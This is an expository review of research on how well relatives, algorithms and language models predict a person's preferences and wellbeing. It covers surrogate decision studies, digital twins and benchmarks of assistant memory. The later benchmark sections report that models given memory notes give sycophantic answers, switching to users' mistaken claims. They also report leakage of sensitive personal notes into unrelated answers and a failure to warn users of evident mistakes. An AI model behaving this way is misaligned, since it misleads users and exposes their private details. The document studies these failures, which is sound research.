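A long record of someone's behaviour can reveal patterns they have missed. Suppose a father says his family comes first, but has cancelled 40 of the last 50 dinners he planned with his children, each time for a reason that seemed good on the day. He remembers the reasons but has never counted the cancellations. An assistant with his calendar could give him the total. He could not easily get it by introspection, and a week of data would not reveal it.

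The total has several possible explanations, however. He may be failing to live by a value he really holds, he may care more about his work than he admits, or he may be working late to pay for his children's education. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same problem. The assistant can tell him the figure and ask what he makes of it without choosing among the explanations. If it tells him that he does not really put his family first, it relies on an assumption he may have good reason to reject.

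The training material can also mislead, because people write emails and posts for particular readers. A model trained on them may learn how someone wishes to appear, and might then present this image to that person as their true values. Razinsky notes that predictive algorithms help shape the behaviour they predict. A woman who reads that she has always valued ambition may start to act more ambitiously. Psychologists have measured how accurately outsiders and algorithms describe people.

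### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that developers should stop treating a user's preferences as the target of alignment. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. The system would still learn what each user prefers, but it would use separate human judgements about its role to learn how to assist someone with those preferences. Training on human feedback already partly does this, since raters apply standards such as harmlessness.

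They also sketch what a good assistant would do. It would not claim to be certain about what a user wants, or assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it would help the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It would recognise that the user's values can matter more than an immediate request, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, for instance by refusing to help a user harm someone.

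Such an assistant would need to know much less about what is good for a person. If a user were thinking about having a child, it could explain the costs and describe what other parents have reported. It would not have to rank a life with children against a life without them, a comparison that Sobel thinks is impossible. It would also leave the decision with the user, as Mill and Akhlaghi want. Human professionals often work this way. A librarian can help a reader find books on emigration without knowing whether emigrating would be good for them.

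The proposal still requires some judgements about a person's good. The assistant is supposed to allow only "normatively acceptable" ways for a user's values to change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They also suggest that an assistant might talk an angry user out of something contrary to the user's better nature, which requires some idea of what that better nature is.

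Even an assistant that only gives information has to choose what to mention. A woman who has learned to expect little may ask how to make a small amount of food last until Friday. An assistant could answer accurately, respect her choices and never mention a food programme she qualifies for. Most people would call this a poor answer, because they think being well fed would be good for her whether or not she asked about it.

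Different roles can also require different behaviour. If Alice asks for the burger she earlier told her assistant not to give her, a waiter would bring it and a personal trainer would object, and both would be doing their jobs well. People use a general-purpose assistant in both ways, so its role alone does not determine what it should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. That decision could give developers a rule about which of Alice's instructions to follow, but they would still need evidence about Alice to know whether the rule was good for her.

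## Studies of how well people and algorithms know a person

Researchers can test how well a judge knows someone by having the judge predict that person's answer to a question and comparing the prediction with the person's own answer. The judge may be a spouse, a statistical model or a language model. The scores mean little without a baseline, because a judge who knows nothing about someone can often do well by guessing the most common answer.

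### Relatives who choose for a patient

When a patient cannot make decisions and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named in advance or the next of kin, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers cannot check that choice with an unconscious patient, so they put imaginary scenarios to people who can still answer. In one, a stroke has left the person in a coma for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops. Each person says what they would want, and their surrogate separately predicts the answer.

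*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (David Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not.

A year later, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a crude rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. It gives every patient in a scenario the same answer. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule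 was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent, so on average knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over the rule. Both figures are well above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios involved familiar situations such as comas. The rule and the surrogates may have been right about different patients, so a surrogate's knowledge could still be useful in combination with the rule.

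A study of hypothetical strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how a high score can hide this. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.18 in this scenario and −0.02 in one about joining a clinical trial.

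Later reviews have found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers dementia studies in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. In one study in the dementia review, of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with much better predictions. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. A structured conversation may teach a relative more than an ordinary one does, but these studies are too small to establish that.

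### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed developing the survey rule into a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient wants. Critics objected that even accurate predictions would treat the patient as a member of a group. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a version called the P4. A language model fine-tuned on material about the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and social media posts, would predict what the patient would choose.

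The P4 is still mostly a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They draw encouragement from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke and colleagues used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. Their models predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added details about the participant's own preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

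This is good evidence that a model can match or beat a partner at this particular question. How much the personal details contribute to its accuracy depends on how many people want resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a model that always predicted yes would be right 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would be less than six percentage points more accurate.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's messages include something relevant, such as a remark about life support, the family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning discards the context, including whether the patient was joking, whom they were talking to and how long ago. If the messages include nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns in the general population while still sounding like the patient, which could mislead a distressed family.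 Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that quotes relevant passages, with their dates and sources, and lets the family and doctors interpret them.

Marchegiani is right that families need to know whether a prediction is based on the patient's own words. The argument is weaker on accuracy, because someone still has to work out what the quotations imply about a particular treatment, and relatives are not very good at this. A hundred remarks that each reveal a little might also support a prediction that no single quotation would justify, but this would have to be tested.

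*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, which are moral judgements and not choices about the person's own treatment. Showing the models 20 of the person's other decisions hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, so the decisions contained enough information to predict a person fairly well, but the language models made little use of it. More recently, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reported 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. As the stroke study shows, such a figure needs to be compared with how often a single answer for everyone would have been right.

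Earp and colleagues accept that no method of predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes can be fully validated. If the patient dies, nobody can ask them, and if they recover, the illness may have changed what they want. People also change their minds without falling ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites research finding that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A model's prediction could therefore be correct when it is made and wrong a few months later.

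### Digital twins

Survey answers are easier to study than end-of-life decisions, because the people are available to answer. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that is given a person's earlier answers or an interview transcript and then answers new questions as that person would.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They held back the answers to some tasks, had digital twins of the participants predict them, and had the participants repeat the same tasks at least two weeks later. The twins' predictions were 71.7 per cent accurate and the participants' repeat answers 81.7 per cent, so the twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves.

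That ratio overstates how well the twins did, because random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, which is 72 per cent of the participants' own consistency. The twins' score was a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. Their errors were also systematic. One task offered a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10 per cent of those affected. About 45 per cent of the participants refused it, compared with 4 per cent of their twins.

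The same team and others then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a given article or apply for a given job. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared full twins with models given less information. It defined accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale, so the table also converts it to points on a 1-to-7 scale.

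| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers reduced the average error by about a hundredth of a point compared with demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full twins' answers were much closer to the demographic models' answers than to those of the people they represented. But the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.20, so the extra answers helped the twins rank people a little better. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave no better results overall.

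Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys, for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview questions or with other questions in the survey.

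| Basis for the prediction | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were hardly better than guessing the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to people's own consistency. The questions probably explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics, family and work, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace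 supervisor. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned situations that the earlier surveys had not covered. The newer language model may also have helped.

The advantage disappeared when participants played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the interview and surveys by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Detailed accounts of people's lives helped the model predict what they would say about themselves and their opinions, but not how they would divide money with a stranger.

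Longer records brought diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so about 24 minutes of talk provided most of the benefit. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years. The twins' accuracy rose to 78.8 per cent as they received more of each person's answers, but most of the gain came from the first three quarters of the material.

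With the full record, their twins were also more accurate when given a person's original answers than when given a summary, whichever model they used. Toubia and colleagues likewise found that a summary did worse, but Peng and colleagues found that a careful one worked about as well. Whether summaries work as well as original answers matters for assistants whose long-term memory consists largely of summaries.

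### Why a good correlation can be wrong about one person

Suppose ten people rate their satisfaction with life, and each gives a different whole number from 1 to 10. A model predicts nine of the answers exactly but predicts 4 for the person who answered 8. The correlation between predictions and answers is still 0.91, which researchers in this field would consider outstanding. An assistant that relied on the model would treat that contented person as unhappy.

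Errors are usually spread over everyone instead of falling on one person. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a measure of how much people differ, and the model makes the best use of a correlation r, the typical error that remains is 2 × √(1 − r²):

| Correlation across people | Typical remaining error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |

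A correlation of 0.2, about what the twins in Peng and colleagues' study achieved, removes only 2 per cent of the error. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the prediction would be off by more than 1.7 points for about one person in 20, if the errors follow a bell curve.

Correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift every prediction equally. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, and their full twins might predict 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still wrong by one point. For one outcome in their data, personal information raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

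The right measure of accuracy depends on the use. A market researcher who wants to know whether a new price will put customers off needs the average to be right, so errors about individual customers can cancel out if they go in opposite directions. An assistant that advises one user needs to be right about that user, because errors about other people can't offset its own. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tests the two separately, measuring whether twins reproduce an experiment's average effect and how well each twin tracks the person it models.

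### Wellbeing from likes, posts and phones

Some researchers have tried to infer people's wellbeing from their device use alone. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. They could usually tell Democrats from Republicans, but their predictions of life satisfaction correlated at only 0.17 with people's own ratings. They suggested that this correlation was low because likes build up over years, whereas a questionnaire about satisfaction partly reflects the mood of the day.

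To help someone, an assistant would need to know when that person was doing better or worse than usual. A model's accuracy across people is a poor guide to whether it can detect this. Suppose Priya rates her mood at 7, 8 and 9 on three days, and Tom rates his at 3, 4 and 5. If a model always predicts 8 for Priya and 4 for Tom, its predictions have a correlation of 0.93 with the six ratings but don't distinguish either person's good days from their bad ones.

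In 2017, Orianna DeMasi, Konrad Kording and Benjamin Recht reviewed studies that used phones and similar devices to monitor mental wellbeing, and found that about 77 per cent did not compare their algorithm with a guess based on each person's usual state. For some measures of mood, that guess alone explained over 80 per cent of the variation in the data.

Individual studies fit this criticism. In 2013, the developers of the app MoodScope reported that, after two months of learning about each person, it could infer the daily moods of 32 people from their calls, messages and app use with 93 per cent accuracy. Three years later, Joost Asselbergs and colleagues tried a similar method on 27 students, and their models did worse than simple guesses made without the phone data. A system may learn a person's normal mood from two months of phone records, but it is much less clear that it can detect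 from them when that mood has changed.

### Life with a disability, from outside and inside

Predictions about a whole way of life can be wrong for an entire group. In a survey of 714 American doctors, published by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues in 2021, 82 per cent thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others. Disabled people often describe their lives more favourably. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this the "disability paradox" in 1999, after interviewing people with serious and lasting disabilities, 54 per cent of whom rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The two findings are compatible, because a group in which about half the people rate their lives highly could still be worse off on average than everyone else, and the doctors' answers do not show how large they thought the difference was.

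Jason Riis and colleagues measured the size of the error more directly in 2005. They gave handheld computers to 49 people on haemodialysis, a demanding treatment for kidney failure, and to 49 healthy people, and prompted them to record their moods throughout one week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients reported feeling.

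One explanation is that outsiders think about what a disabled person has lost and forget how much people adapt. Another is that patients use the scale differently, so that a 7 from someone who has been very ill means less than a 7 from someone who has not. A third is that they have lowered their hopes, as people with adaptive preferences do. The week of mood records makes it less likely that the patients just overstated how good their lives were when they looked back, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

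A 2006 study of colostomies, in which surgeons redirect the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, suggests that ignorance may not fully explain why outsiders rate a condition worse than patients do. Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. People whose colostomies had been reversed rated the condition about as badly as the general public did, and worse than current patients did. These former patients knew what living with a colostomy was like, though they may have remembered it as worse than it was. Current patients would also have given up some time to be rid of theirs, and someone can badly want a condition to end even if they are in good spirits most of the day.

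The dispute matters for the surrogate studies, where the correct answer is whatever the patient says about a condition they have usually never experienced. In a study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, most seriously ill patients rated needing a feeding tube, or needing care from others, as equal to death or worse. Some of them may have made the same mistake as the healthy people who imagined dialysis. A predictor that perfectly reproduced their answers would also reproduce any such mistake.

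### Using a person's own answer as the standard

Matching the patient's answer is the right test for a surrogate whose task is to choose as the patient would. It is a weaker test of whether the surrogate knows what is good for the patient, and many surrogates seem to be thinking about that instead. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of mainly white, educated American women in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* also found that surrogates could not entirely set aside their own wishes. If a daughter refuses a treatment that her father would have accepted, researchers would record the same error whether she was imposing her own fear of risk or had noticed how badly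 the last treatment affected him.

The design can even penalise a judge for seeing something that the person has missed. Suppose a woman in a new job rates her life at 8 out of 10, while a close friend who has watched her stop sleeping and seeing people predicts 5. The friend's prediction is scored as wrong by three points, while a model that has read the woman's cheerful messages and predicts 8 gets a perfect score. If she says a year later that she was miserable, the friend was right by her later standard, but a study that ended on the day of the rating would not include that later judgement.

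Asking people the same question twice does not solve this problem, because it measures only how consistent they are. In the twin studies, which repeated questions after a few weeks, someone who was mistaken about their own life in the same way both times would count as perfectly consistent. Researchers can learn more by following people for longer, or by comparing their answers with their sleep, their health and what their friends observe, but the results may disagree. Current and former colostomy patients judged the condition differently although all of them had lived with it, and surveying more of them would not show which group was right.

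## Tests of language models given long interaction histories

The digital twins in these studies answered questions in a person's place, whereas an assistant answers the person's own questions and can use earlier conversations to tailor its answers. Researchers have built many tests of how well language models tailor answers in this way, but most measure something narrower than whether the user is better off.

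### How an assistant uses a history

A language model retains nothing between conversations unless its developer adds a memory system. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works in three steps. First, a language model reads a conversation and extracts short notes about the user. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant, often by converting the question and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picking the closest matches. It then adds those notes to the text the model reads before answering.

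Commercial assistants often skip the retrieval step. They usually put the same set of notes at the start of every conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Memory systems also differ in what they store. Mem0 keeps separate facts, while LightMem condenses conversations into summaries (*MemSyco-Bench*, 2026).

Suppose builders are refitting Leila's kitchen in March. She likes cooking, but she writes to her assistant, "I can't stand cooking this week. What can I make with just a kettle?" The assistant saves the note "Dislikes cooking, prefers meals without preparation", which leaves out the builders and the words "this week". In October, she asks for ideas for an evening class. Because of the note, the assistant doesn't mention the local cookery course, and she chooses pottery. Her reply doesn't reveal the mistake, because she never saw the option she would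 have preferred. In December, she comes home tired and asks for a quick dinner. The assistant suggests a ready meal, she eats it, and the assistant saves "Often eats ready meals". The two notes seem to confirm each other, although the first led to the second.

Leila is invented, but researchers have also audited the notes that ChatGPT keeps about real users.

More careful notes would help. In *QUMem*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who says in one conversation that they prefer concise code and that their current project must work with Python 3.9. The preference may apply to later projects but the requirement does not, so their system stores the two separately. It also links each note to its source messages and their place in the history, and sorts notes into facts, preferences and more general "insights". For example, it might record the fact that a user joined a swimming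 club, their preference for swimming classes with a supportive environment, and the insight that they tend to choose low-pressure exercise. The insight could be useful if the user asks about yoga, but it goes well beyond what the user did and could lead the system to infer a lasting aversion to competition from one choice of club.

### Remembering a preference and applying it

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test made up of long histories of simulated users whose circumstances and preferences change. *PersonaVLM* (2026), which uses the test, describes it as multiple-choice questions on topics such as what the user currently prefers and why they changed their mind. The original study tested 15 models, which had particular trouble with new situations and long histories.

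Newer systems do much better, but unevenly. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the right answer with Wang and colleagues' memory system. A token is a short piece of text, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

| What the question requires | 32,000 tokens of history | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts the user shared | 73% | 87% | 90% |
| Recalling why a preference changed | 90% | 93% | 93% |
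| Recommending something that fits the user's preferences | 84% | 80% | 69% |
| Applying what it knows to a new situation | 82% | 77% | 65% |
| Suggesting new ideas | 60% | 47% | 44% |

With longer histories, the system recalled facts better but used them less well. The questions differ between the three history lengths, so length may not be the only cause. Even so, a recall score is evidently a poor measure of whether the system's advice will suit the user.

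In the first PersonaMem, users often state their preferences. The second version, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has 1,000 invented users who reveal them indirectly, as when someone shows an interest in climbing by asking for help with an email to a climbing club. Leading models did poorly. Success depended more on reasoning than on handling or memorising long texts, and a small model trained for the task beat GPT-5. In both versions, however, the right answer is whatever the researchers wrote in the invented user's profile. A model can therefore learn which hints usually go with which profiles without learning whether real people who give the same hints want the same things.

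### Predicting what real users did

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead started from more than a million real interactions on Meta's social networks, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each simulated user from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then inferred these users' preferences and wrote names, careers, messages and chatbot conversations for them.

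The researchers required far more evidence than Leila's assistant did. To accept that a user had a lasting preference, they needed about 20 explicit actions supporting it, such as likes, or 100 weaker signs, such as lingering on a post. They also ignored single skipped posts, since the user may just have been busy.

The best of eight setups, in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched through the files itself, scored 53.7 per cent overall. One task was to rank 16 posts, with the one the user would soon engage with first. The score depends on how high that post appears in the top five. The setups scored between 25 and 35 per cent on this task, while a random order would score about 18 per cent if only that post counts. A post that the user opened at midnight and wished they had skipped would be a correct answer, so even a system with a perfect score would not have solved the smart pantry's problem.

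Another task was to recommend posts that suited a hidden motive, such as a private worry or an unmet need. No setup scored above 25 per cent. But a language model had inferred these motives from patterns in hashtags, so a high score would mainly show that two models interpret hashtags in the same way. Nobody could check the motives by asking the user, because none of the histories came from a single real person.

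The task closest to looking after a user's interests required the assistant to notice when the user was about to make a mistake and decide, without prompting, whether to warn them. For example, the user's calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York, but they ask about a train to Newark in New Jersey. All eight setups scored between 8 and 13 per cent on this task. Opus 4.8 scored 89 per cent when there was no reason to interrupt and the assistant should have said nothing. This suggests that the model was cautious about interrupting rather than able to tell when a warning was worth giving.

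In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used individual Amazon customers' product reviews, written over several years. The reviews cover 12 domains, including books, electronics and personal care. The researchers tested whether a model could use a customer's record in some domains to predict their behaviour in another. The model had to predict the customer's star rating for a product, rank products by how much they would interest the customer, and write the customer's review and its title.

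Given a customer's full history in the same domain, GPT-5 predicted ratings with an average error of 0.33 stars for books and 0.26 for home and kitchen products. A guess based on the customer's usual rating might also come close, because many customers give nearly everything four or five stars. GPT-5 had more trouble ranking products, scoring 0.15 for books and 0.45 for home and kitchen products on a scale where 1 means always putting the right product first. One memory system, which condensed the history, raised the ranking score for books to 0.23 but increased the average rating error to 0.36 stars.

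Zhang and colleagues describe these tasks as measures of user satisfaction. A star rating expresses an opinion and is better evidence of satisfaction than a click, but a model scores well by reproducing that opinion. If a man gives five stars to a different crash diet book every January, the best possible model will predict five stars for the next one, even if none of the diets worked. For written reviews, the test measures how closely the model's wording matches the customer's, which is even less related to whether the purchase did them any good.

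### When memory makes answers worse

A system can remember a true fact about someone and still use it badly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage, where notes about one part of a user's life improperly affect an answer about another. They also test for memory-induced sycophancy, where notes about a user's beliefs or identity lead the model to agree with the user when it should give an objective answer.

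PersistBench contains 200 cases of each kind, plus 100 in which the model should use its notes. Each case has a question and 4 to 16 notes. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate cases and tried them on three models. Another model scored how badly the answers failed, and a search procedure kept producing variations of the cases with the worst failures. The researchers then tried the best candidates on three models not used in the search, and people checked that every case was realistic.

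They tested 18 models on the finished cases. The table shows how often the models failed, including how often they neglected notes they should have used.

| Model | Leakage into unrelated topics | Sycophancy | Neglect of useful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

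The medians are not estimates of how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the search favoured cases that cause failures. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy cases close to real use, but the same kind of search produced them. The scoring is also strict, because each model answers every question in the first two groups three times and a single bad answer counts as a failure. If the three answers failed independently and every case were equally hard, a model that failed on 22 per cent of its answers would fail on 1 − 0.78³, or about 53 per cent, of the cases, and one that failed on 69 per cent of its answers would fail on about 97 per cent of the cases. Some cases are harder than others, so the real failure rates for single answers are probably somewhat higher than 22 and 69 per cent.

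The failures seem to come from the notes. Randomly swapping notes between cases cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate, and removing the notes substantially reduced sycophancy.

Filtering the notes reduced two problems but made a third much worse. When the system used only notes whose wording closely matched the question, leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, on average across the models in this experiment. But the models then failed to use helpful notes 97 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to relevance. A note about a cherry allergy may have little in common with a question about what to order at a French restaurant, yet it may be the most important thing the assistant knows about the user.

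Bensal and colleagues studied what happens when an assistant has already corrected a user. They simulated conversations in which, for example, a user claims that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. Later, a model answers a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Among the questions that the model answers correctly without any history, the researchers count how often it switches to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

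| What the model reads before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The whole conversation contains everything in the notes, so the harm comes from how the memory systems select and present that information. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 notes per conversation about a moral dilemma, and tended to keep the user's claim and drop the correction. Whether the assistant had agreed with the user or firmly objected made little difference with Mem0, but if the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell from about 42 to 7 per cent. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both speakers, the rate fell to 13 per cent, even though the summaries were about as condensed as the notes.

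Zep, which sells one of the tested systems, replied that the researchers had instructed the model to answer "solely" from its notes. The prompt that Bensal and colleagues print for these questions contains no such instruction and only lists the notes before the question. Presentation did affect the results, however. When they presented the same notes as ordinary conversation, the average rate across systems for moral dilemmas fell from 31 to 20 per cent.

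The moral dilemmas are also imperfect evidence of error, because their marked answers can be disputed. In one, a bully demands lunch money from a class, and a boy called Sam can either stand up to him or run away. Standing up to him is marked as correct, and the user's view that it is safer to walk away is marked as a misconception. Many sensible parents would agree with the user. A changed answer here may reflect a reasonable value, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates how often memory led the model into a real mistake. The effect was much smaller on the science questions, which do not have this problem.

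### Asking users when memory helps

These tests don't show whether people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to judge answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Each participant used their account to produce a profile of themselves and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. A model answered each question twice, once with nine relevant notes about the participant and once without any. For each person, the study kept the 15 pairs of answers in which the notes seemed to make the most difference.

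When the model was told to use the notes where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, they preferred the answer with memory in 34.6 per cent and the answer without it in 49.3 per cent. Participants tended to prefer the personalised answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but not those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

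Automatic judges favoured personalisation much more than participants did. On the pairs where participants had a clear preference, participants chose the answer with memory 45 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a GPT-5.2 judge and 81 per cent for a widely available reward model. Training an assistant to score well with these judges would make it use personal details more often than its users wanted.

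The researchers therefore trained their own model on the participants' choices. It compares two answers on 12 features, such as length and whether the notes are relevant, and combines the differences in a weighted sum:

P(user prefers the answer with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x is a difference in one feature, each w is a weight learned from the choices, and b is a constant. The weight for relevance was 0.386, so if the notes were one standard deviation more relevant, the odds that the user preferred the personalised answer were e^0.386, or about 1.5, times as high. Unwarranted assumptions about the user lowered the odds. But the largest weight, 0.646, was for having more headings than the other answer, and the second largest was for being longer.

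The model predicted 72.8 per cent of clear preferences among people who were not in its training data. Always choosing the answer produced without memory would have been right 55 per cent of the time, and the GPT-5.2 judge was right 58 per cent of the time. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, and chose the same answer in 74 per cent of those where they had first expressed a clear preference. A better model could still be right more than 74 per cent of the time. If each choice matched a person's settled opinion 85 per cent of the time, two choices would agree about 74 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and a model that predicted the settled opinion would be right 85 per cent of the time.

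This is good evidence of which answers people like. An assistant that learned from it would probably be less intrusive, and it would also learn to add headings. But the participants judged each answer when they read it, so someone who preferred a flattering answer about a business plan would have trained the model to give such answers, regardless of how the business later turned out.

### From behaviour to motives

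In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why people do things. They cite the inversion problem and argue that assistants that only repeat or speed up existing behaviour can work against the user. For example, a student may ask ChatGPT to do her homework even though she wants to master the subject.

The system first describes what the user did in factual statements, using a record such as chat logs or screenshots. A language model then looks for groups of observations that repeat or contradict one another, and proposes a motive for each. One observation can belong to several groups. For example, if a user juggles many administrative tasks and volunteers for extra work, the system may infer that they tend to take on too much. If the same user has also left several important tasks unfinished, it may infer that they do the administrative work to put those tasks off.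 The system then treats these conclusions as new observations and repeats the process, which can connect behaviour from different days and applications.

In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions averaged 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, compared with −0.37 and 1.72 for an existing method. Zhao and colleagues say that the added depth did not sacrifice accuracy, though the average accuracy score was lower. One would expect lower accuracy from a system that goes further beyond its evidence. It is easy to be right that "Amy uses Overleaf to write her paper", but "Amy prefers Overleaf because it makes her feel like a serious academic" is a guess about her mind, and she might simply need it to work with her co-authors.

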